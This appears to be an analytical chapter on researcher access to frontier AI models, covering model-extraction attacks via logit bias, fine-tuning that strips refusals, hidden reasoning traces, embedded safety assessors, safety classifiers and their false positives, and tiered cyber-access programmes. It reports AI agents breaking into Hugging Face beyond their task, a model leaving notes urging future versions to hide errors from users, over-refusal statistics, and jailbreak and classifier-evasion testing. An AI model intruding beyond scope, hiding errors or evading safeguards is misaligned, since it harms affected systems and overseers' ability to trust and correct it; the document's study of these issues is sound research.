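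Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial interface that returned every score, but in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* they showed that the available functions leaked enough information to recover part of a model. With OpenAI's permission, they found the hidden widths of five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that all five were exactly right. For two small older models, ada and babbage, they also recovered the matrix **W** up to a linear transformation, at a cost of $4 and $12 respectively. They estimated that doing this for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but they didn't try it. At OpenAI's request, they left those models' widths out of the paper.

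The discovery matters mainly because a model's width often correlates with its total number of parameters, which companies treat as secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extend the result to other layers. But they were the first to extract precise information about a deployed model of this kind, and better methods might extract more.

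OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, with defences like those the paper proposes. Each proposed defence makes the interface less useful in some way. Removing logit bias ends its legitimate uses, and replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens preserves only some of them. Adding random noise to the scores makes them less useful. A more selective defence forbids requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together, since having both makes the attack about ten times cheaper. If an interface has ten functions, forbidding one pair leaves 767 combinations, while removing one function leaves 511. Forbidding the pair only makes the attack more expensive, however, and the paper shows that attackers can recover scores even from an interface that returns no log-probabilities.

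Some interfaces have lacked log-probabilities from the start. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released in 2024, did not return them, and Anthropic's interface did not offer them either. If the only worry is revealing a model's size, withholding log-probabilities from every researcher seems excessive. A developer could give them to people who have signed a confidentiality agreement, as Bucknall and Trager suggest for sensitive access in general.

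### Fine-tuning

The case for restricting fine-tuning is stronger. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and the model's refusals depend on the same weights as everything else it does, so the developer cannot lock the refusals separately. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, undid most of its safeguards. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened them, though by less. A company that fine-tunes a model to answer its customers' questions may therefore weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

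OpenAI introduced fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo with an automatic check that rejects training examples if they conflict with the company's safety standards. This check isn't enough if harmless examples can also make a model less safe, so the developer also has to test the fine-tuned model. OpenAI later added automated safety tests of fine-tuned models.

Strict checks would have prevented some valuable research. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's public interface to fine-tune GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This was an important finding about how bad behaviour spreads from one task to others. The researchers could make it only because OpenAI let them train a leading model on data that a cautious reviewer might have rejected.

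Almost three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample involved fine-tuning. Their interviewees wanted at least ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and wanted to know exactly what the developer's training procedure did. Fine-tuning can also help people for whom a model works poorly. Kembery and colleagues give the example of speakers of languages with little written material, who lose the most if a developer withdraws access to fine-tuning.

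Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) compared the deep access that seven companies gave safety researchers in July 2025. OpenAI had a public interface for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model learns from scores instead of example answers. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI published the weights of their best models, which anyone could then fine-tune. Google DeepMind and xAI had published weights only for lesser models, Gemma 3 and Grok-1. For Anthropic, the indicator listed only the employee-level access given to one person, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Researchers studying how fine-tuning affected the strongest closed models therefore depended mainly on OpenAI, which could change its terms.

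### Reasoning traces

Since late 2024 many models have written out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI released its first such model, o1, in September 2024. The company showed users a summary of the trace but hid the full text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor traces for signs of manipulation.

Competitive advantage here largely means protection against distillation, the training of one model on another's output. People and models in training both learn more from a worked solution than from a result alone. Seeing that 17 × 23 = 391 teaches one fact, but seeing that 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51 and 340 + 51 = 391 teaches a method that works for other numbers. Bucknall and Trager warned in 2023 that distillation was a cheap way to build up a weaker model's abilities. Output that includes reasoning traces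 is more useful for this purpose, as DeepSeek demonstrated in January 2025 when it trained small open-weight models on the output of its own reasoning model, R1, whose traces users could read in full.

Other companies moved towards OpenAI's policy. Google replaced the traces of its Gemini models with summaries in May 2025. Anthropic had shown the full traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but that same month it began to condense the longer traces of Claude 4. It invited customers who needed the full traces to contact its sales staff. Programmers objected, especially to Google's change. They had used the traces to find the step at which a model misread an instruction, and a summary often omits that step. They were also paying for text they couldn't see.

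OpenAI's monitoring argument deserves more attention than the commercial one. If a developer trains a model to keep its trace presentable, the training may remove harmful plans from the trace without stopping the model from carrying them out. OpenAI therefore wanted to leave the trace untouched, but an untouched trace may contain things that no company would want to show its customers. Kembery and colleagues add that published traces might make safeguards easier to defeat. These reasons for keeping traces from the general public apply much less to a researcher who studies deception in models and would accept confidentiality. A summary written by another model is a poor substitute for the trace in that research.

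A few outsiders do get raw traces. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, their most capable internal models and the raw traces. In November 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce still described raw traces as part of the "privileged access" it had negotiated with OpenAI.

### Assessors inside OpenAI

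OpenAI has let outsiders test early, unreleased versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Pressure for more outside testing grew after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

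OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out their own terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of what OpenAI wrote about all four. In these agreements, a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

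| Assessor | Task | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months on whether models work covertly against their developers and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and testing, monitoring records | One run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
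| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw traces, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | No published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Use of interpretability to monitor and debug training runs | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, without further detail | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

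This goes well beyond a public interface. Apollo can also see relevant code and the results of training runs, including available traces and the rewards the model received, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same article reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, began leaving notes advising future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who can query only the finished model has little chance of discovering when such behavior began. Goodfire's work marks a change from 2023, when Bucknall and Trager's interviewees thought interpretability was too immature for the largest models.

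The access still falls short of what Altman promised, as Transluce itself says. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may hold substantive conversations only with people OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company if anyone else approaches them. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standard for such arrangements exists yet, and that it expects to deepen them. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the September promise an "overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He may hold a grudge, but he had been the technical contact for two of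 the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's control over scope matters more than the missing messages. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote where OpenAI admits that the agreed study is narrower. By early December Apollo was complaining too. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". An assessor confined to one part may find nothing wrong there and be unable to assess the rest.

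OpenAI accepted some terms that protect the assessors' independence. It may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms should at least let readers learn how much the assessors were unable to check.

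Anthropic appears to have gone further by deciding to give METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, from October 2026, collects reactions to the decision. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed it but doubted that six people could audit a leading laboratory, because employee-level access also brings an employee's volume of documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his doubt. Three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's.

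These agreements change little for researchers whom no company chooses. They still rely on the public interface, and the assessors' tasks don't answer their questions. A linguist who needs log-probabilities, or a student who wants to compare a model before and after safety training, gains nothing from an audit of OpenAI's largest training run. Some benefits reach everyone. thezvi reports that OpenAI has since released data on the perplexity of its models over time, and the assessors intend to publish reports. But Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from its other results.

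Other scientists will then have trouble checking the assessors' work. A university group that doubts one of Transluce's conclusions can't rerun the test, because it has neither the traces nor OpenAI's internal evaluations. It could look for similar behaviour through the public interface, but it wouldn't have the agreed terms that protect an invited assessor. If it found none, it wouldn't know whether Transluce was wrong or the public model was different.

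Bucknall and Trager's research API would have served this group better, because any qualified researcher could apply and an independent board could review the request. Under the November agreements, OpenAI chooses the organisations, approves Transluce's individual staff and decides whether to grant Transluce further access.

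## How does a classifier separate dangerous requests from research?

Limits on subjects such as chemical weapons depend on safety classifiers, because users send too many requests for human reviewers to judge. These classifiers are usually small language models trained only to score how dangerous a conversation looks. Two Anthropic research papers describe how the company builds its classifiers, and in June 2026 Anthropic relied on these classifiers to sell its strongest model to the public.

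### From written rules to a block

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a list of plain-English rules called a constitution. For chemical weapons, the forbidden topics include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The permitted topics include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the permitted topics, the classifier blocks too many harmless requests.

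A classifier learns from examples, so the researchers had to turn the rules into examples. They used a language model that had not been trained to refuse, and had it write requests under each heading and then answer them. They labeled each example according to its heading. They made more examples by translating and rephrasing these and by disguising them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added many harmless conversations, collected from contractors rather than customers.

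They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it, and after each token it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If an answer opens with the history of a poison and moves on to its manufacture, the score should start low and then rise. The timing matters because users see the text as it appears, and the system can't take it back. During testing, a programming error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success turned out to depend on that error.

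The classifiers produce scores, and the developer must choose the threshold above which the system blocks. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding limits on false positives. On a public collection of real chatbot conversations, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the share of harmless multi-turn exchanges that the system refused. The developer therefore decides how often to inconvenience harmless users, and a better classifier catches more jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives.

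The developer also chooses what happens when the classifier blocks a request. The system can refuse it or use a fallback, which means handing it to a less capable model.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants tried to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively participated and spent about 4,700 hours on it, though the estimate could be off by a third or more. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

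But the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, so the company couldn't have sold it. The test didn't penalize refusing harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have passed it perfectly.

The researchers then built an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not included in its training, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The improved method produced more false positives, on about 1.74% of traffic, when it used the prototype's broader rules.

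These are good results, but they come from different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with the low refusal rate faced only automated attacks.

The tests support using a separate classifier instead of relying on the main model to refuse. On a sample of the testers' prompts, refusal training alone reduced the success rate of attacks only from about 16% to 14%. Adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

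### A cheaper successor

An answer can look harmless by itself but be dangerous as a reply to a particular question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this, so they replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. Testers then found serious weaknesses at roughly half the rate, but the exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the two it replaced.

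To save money, the system divides the work into two stages. The first classifier uses little compute, reads all the traffic, and sends about a tenth of it to a better classifier for a decision. The first classifier blocks nothing itself, so it can raise many false alarms without interrupting users. In the final version, a linear probe replaces it. The probe is little more than a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes while it answers, so it adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the probe's score with the second classifier's.

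Anthropic produced all the figures below. An attack counts as a serious weakness here if it gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost of the classifiers (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Share of real traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
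| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is impressive, although the paper's fortyfold figure is relative to its own exchange classifier. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the older pair of classifiers.

Most of the drop in false positives since 2025 probably comes from different rules and thresholds, and little of it from the new design. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% with the 0.38% of 2025, but in their own comparison the older pair blocked only 0.073%, and the two systems without a probe blocked less than the final one.

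The evidence on the final version's robustness is also thin, because testers found only one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts and 1,736 hours. At the older pair's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The final version may therefore be no more robust than its predecessor. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in the final version. They also found none in the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty programme later found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

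One finding bears directly on research. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests that even a good classifier blocks may be harmless. Suppose that people send a model 1,000,000 requests, of which 20 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others will block 19 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 264 blocked requests is then dangerous, so a developer who treated every block as a sign of bad intent would be wrong about 5,000 times.

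Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The first and last rows of this table are invented too.

| Threshold | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests blocked | Extra harmless blocks for each extra dangerous request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16 of 20 | 1,000 | |
| Middle | 19 of 20 | 5,000 | about 1,300 |
| Low | 20 of 20 | 30,000 | 25,000 |

Blocking the last dangerous request also blocks almost twenty times as many harmless ones as blocking each of the three before it. The numbers will differ for real classifiers, but the same problem arises because the requests nearest the threshold are the hardest to tell apart.

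A 95% catch rate also overstates the protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to get one past the classifier within 14 tries. But one answer is seldom enough to build a weapon, so the tests concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Someone who needs ten such answers would get all of them about 0.6% of the time.

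### What an average hides

The same multiplication works against honest researchers. Suppose a biologist has 50 questions for a project, and the classifier has a 10% chance of blocking each one. The chance that it blocks none of them is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5%. On average, it blocks five.

A low overall rate is compatible with this. If biologists like her send 4% of all requests, and everyone else's requests trigger the classifier 0.1% of the time, the overall rate is:

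(0.04 × 10%) + (0.96 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.5%

Someone outside biology could ask 50 questions with a 95% chance of never being blocked. The developer would report a false-positive rate of 0.5%, which would match neither that person's experience nor a biologist's.

In practice, blocks aren't independent. A virologist may have almost every question blocked, while a botanist may have none. More than 0.5% of biologists would then never be blocked, and some would lose far more than five answers. Sharma and colleagues saw some of this concentration in their results, where false positives increased more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

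### One model, two products

Claude Fable 5 is the largest public test of this approach so far. In April 2026, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations that defend important software, because it considered the model too dangerous for general release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

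On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation. Mythos 5 was for organisations that already had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic lifted its cybersecurity restrictions. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry restrictions but with the cybersecurity ones. All versions have the same weights, and the two products cost the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the release's technical report, lists another classifier for work that would speed up the development of leading AI models.

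When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gives a somewhat weaker answer instead, and the app tells the user about the switch. Programmers who use the main API get no fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a blocked request fails and the API returns a category of reason for the block, so a researcher's automated experiment may stop halfway. A fallback can also spoil an experiment, because some of the results then come from a different model.

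Anthropic reported on launch day that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions. The company's own figure can only reflect use before the public had the model. It also counts sessions, which may contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and blocks fell at random among them, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The 5% figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.05% in Cunningham and colleagues' paper.

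thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the arrangement on the ground that the public was never going to get Mythos 5. Without the broad classifiers, people would have had Opus 4.8 all the time instead of 5% of the time. This is a good answer to most users' complaints, since they gained a better model and lost nothing. It offers little to a biologist. At launch Fable 5 fell back on most questions about biology and chemistry, so for her own work she had roughly the model she had before. Anthropic narrowed that filter in August by rewriting its rules and retraining the classifier.

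### The safety margin

Some of these false positives were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block requests it knows are probably harmless, so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls this band of probably harmless but blocked requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also limits the harm from minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow.

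Anthropic has published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish. One is penetration testing, which means trying to break into a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
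| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to people it knows |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs, installing patches | Allow, with some false positives |

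Professionals do the work in the second row every day. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful uses there differ in who is doing the work and with whose permission, and a classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either. The classifier blocks the whole category, including requests from researchers, and vetting programmes identify the legitimate users instead.

The boundary between the second and third rows depends on whether other models could find the flaw. That is a sensible test of uplift, but the classifier can't tell from the request whether they could. A programmer who asks for a check of her code doesn't know whether it contains an obvious flaw or an obscure one, and the classifier has to act before anyone knows. The boundary should also move whenever a competitor releases a better model. A wide margin is a crude way to deal with both problems.

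If a developer tells users about every block, thezvi notes, attackers learn where the boundary lies, and the developer has to leave more room for error. Outside findings can have the same effect. In June, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards, which led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, even though the technique was of very little use to attackers, since by Anthropic's account it had exposed only routine defensive work.

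### How robust are Fable 5's safeguards?

Anthropic's tests suggest that Fable 5's classifiers work fairly well, but most of the tests were easier than a real attack. In one, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks, though nobody was trying to evade the classifiers. In another, an unnamed outside partner sent single harmful requests, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none. A serious attacker would use longer conversations and techniques that aren't public. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns and could start again whenever it was blocked. Fable 5 resisted these attacks better than earlier models did, but Anthropic concedes that most of the tasks were simple and unlike real cyberattacks.

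Participants in a bug bounty were given more freedom and found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Once the system was public, a thousand people trying for an hour each would match that on the first day. The most worrying result of the launch is that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a complete one.

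The system card describes the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Anthropic's stated goal is to make jailbreaks so slow and expensive that it can catch people before they use one widely. To help it do this, Anthropic supplements the classifiers by keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days. This retention is a drawback for researchers with confidential data, even if the classifiers never block them.

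### What later versions cost

Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks. For Fable 5.1 in September, it kept a wide safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, Anthropic's less restricted model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, kept the same division into two products. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures from early testing, in which Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If nearly all blocks fall in these two subjects, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity,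 since (0.75 × 60%) + (0.25 × 40%) = 55%.

Fewer blocks can mean that the classifier stops fewer harmless requests by mistake or that it misses more dangerous ones. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would make this an improvement, but the claim rests on its own testing. Researchers probably lose more than they did in June when a cybersecurity request is blocked, because it still goes to Opus 4.8 while Fable has become much more capable. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

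Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* provides the most direct measure of how much the restrictions hinder science. It compares Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests how well AI agents carry out scientific research tasks. Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. By comparison, Fable 5.1 scored 22 points lower than Fable 5.2. The classifiers therefore make little difference to someone whose work resembles this benchmark.

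Not all research resembles the tasks in a benchmark. On any benchmark, the gap between scores with and without the classifiers is roughly the share of tasks that trigger them multiplied by the average loss on those tasks. A gap of 0.7 points could mean that 7% of the tasks triggered a block and the success rate on them fell by 10 points, or that 2% triggered a block and the rate fell by 35 points. A researcher whose every task triggers the classifiers suffers the whole loss, which can't be calculated from the gap alone.

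A score also leaves out interruptions. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the system card for the original Fable 5, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a coding test, hit a safety block and fell back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 still scored only slightly below Mythos 5, so Opus 4.8 evidently completed many of the interrupted tasks, which favours fallback over refusal. But without automatic fallback, about one in five of a programmer's attempts would have stopped.

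In the subjects that the classifiers cover most heavily, Anthropic's comparison includes scores for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2. Mythos scored 89.6% for rediscovering 1,829 known software flaws and 85.1% for designing proteins that bind to a chosen target. A security researcher or protein designer without access to Mythos can't tell from these scores how much Fable would help. In the system card for the first Fable, Fable 5 scored about as well as Opus 4.8 wherever the classifiers triggered, which suggests a rough answer.

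## How do security researchers get functions that the public cannot use?

Public models refuse to help with much of security professionals' work, so OpenAI and Anthropic both run trusted-access programmes for them. Each company started with a fairly simple programme in the first half of 2026 and later divided it into tiers. Members of higher tiers can do more but must first prove more about themselves.

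### From finding a flaw to using it

Security work is hard to filter because finding a flaw, proving it and exploiting it are successive steps of one task. A researcher who reads a program and suspects a flaw often can't be sure until she makes the program misbehave. The code that does this, known as a proof of concept, may be a working exploit that an attacker could run on someone else's machine. The researcher may need it to convince the program's maintainers that the flaw is real, and later to check that their patch works.

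OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how GPT-5.5 responds with and without trusted access when asked for a documented proof of concept for a real flaw. The flaw is in React Server Components, a tool for building websites, and lets an attacker run commands on the server remotely. The public version of GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined to write an exploit and offered defensive help, such as a program that looks for affected versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 built a small vulnerable server, wrote an exploit and tested it on that server.

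OpenAI then asked for a test on a live website, using a harmless command that reports the machine's operating system. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, wrote a program to attack the site. OpenAI's example shows GPT-5.5-Cyber trying that program only on a vulnerable test server, where the attack succeeded.

| Step | Public GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
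|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a system has the flaw, and repair it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write an exploit and try it on a test server | No | Yes | Yes |
| Build a tool that runs the exploit on a live system | No | No | Yes |
| Attack a system without permission | No | No | Forbidden, but the model may be unable to tell |

The published request for the live test gave a web address but didn't say who owned it or whether the owner had agreed to the test. OpenAI therefore has to know its customers, agree with them on what they may use the model for, and monitor what they do.

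### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI opened its first programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited number of invited organisations could ask for more permissive models. Members still weren't allowed to steal data, make or spread malware, or test systems destructively or without permission.

In April OpenAI added more tiers and a model for the highest, GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that this model refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled software, the form a computer runs, without the source code that a programmer wrote. Malware analysts need this because they seldom have the malware's source code. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to the programme, but offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors,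 organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May for people who protect critical infrastructure.

In August, OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with looser safeguards for finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red gives approved customers models trained specifically for security, which can also test whether a flaw is exploitable. The first such model was GPT-5.6-Cyber.

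OpenAI measured how often each version of GPT-5.6 completed advanced security tasks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the tasks, the version in Daybreak Blue 2%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95%. A researcher who joins Blue to write exploits therefore gains almost nothing over the public version. The test contained only advanced tasks, so it doesn't show how useful Blue is for its intended defensive work.

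Even GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses some requests. OpenAI trained it not to look for weak points in live systems. In the May example, GPT-5.5-Cyber would prepare an attack on a live website, so a customer who moved to the newer model may have lost a function as well as gained some.

On 1 September, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release GPT-6 Astra but limit its most advanced security features to a small group of testers. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two months later, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them and help fix them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) says that selected customers in the Daybreak Red tier received it first and that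 OpenAI plans to extend it to the whole tier.

Since these later models came out, researchers outside the top tier have been left with a model that is less capable as well as more likely to refuse. OpenAI said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse less than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable. By contrast, it says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra doesn't refuse. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a given flaw in a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

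Vetting customers doesn't stop a model from going beyond what they asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reporting by CyberScoop, says that OpenAI included a simulation of that attack in GPT-6 Cyber's training. In another test, OpenAI placed a vulnerable service outside the permitted scope. GPT-6 Cyber left it alone in 99.93% of runs, and in all of them when it also had OpenAI's safety instructions. Without those instructions, 10,000 such situations would produce about seven unrequested intrusions.

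### Anthropic's tiers

Anthropic started with far fewer users. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, which gave a handpicked group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* puts the group at about 40 organisations, while RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* gives 50 initial partners. In June Anthropic expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments. The new members included Samsung, Okta, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

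Glasswing gave defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before similar models reached the public or criminals, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic treated models of similar ability very differently that spring. The UK AI Security Institute tested both models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. Ten runs are too few to show that either model is better. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its safeguards in place, while only Anthropic's chosen partners could use Mythos Preview. Much of the difference in access must therefore have come from how far each company trusted its safeguards.

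Anthropic also ran a Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the safeguards on its less powerful Opus and Sonnet models for vetted professionals. On 6 October it merged the program with Glasswing and created three tiers, all of which include Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the conditions. A red team here is a group that attacks an organisation's systems with permission to find weaknesses.

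| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, response to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and payments between banks |
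| What Anthropic checks | Identity or business registration; a description of the work | Also the testers' qualifications, accreditation or earlier work | Also the authority to test such systems, and what the work requires beyond Red Team Access |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

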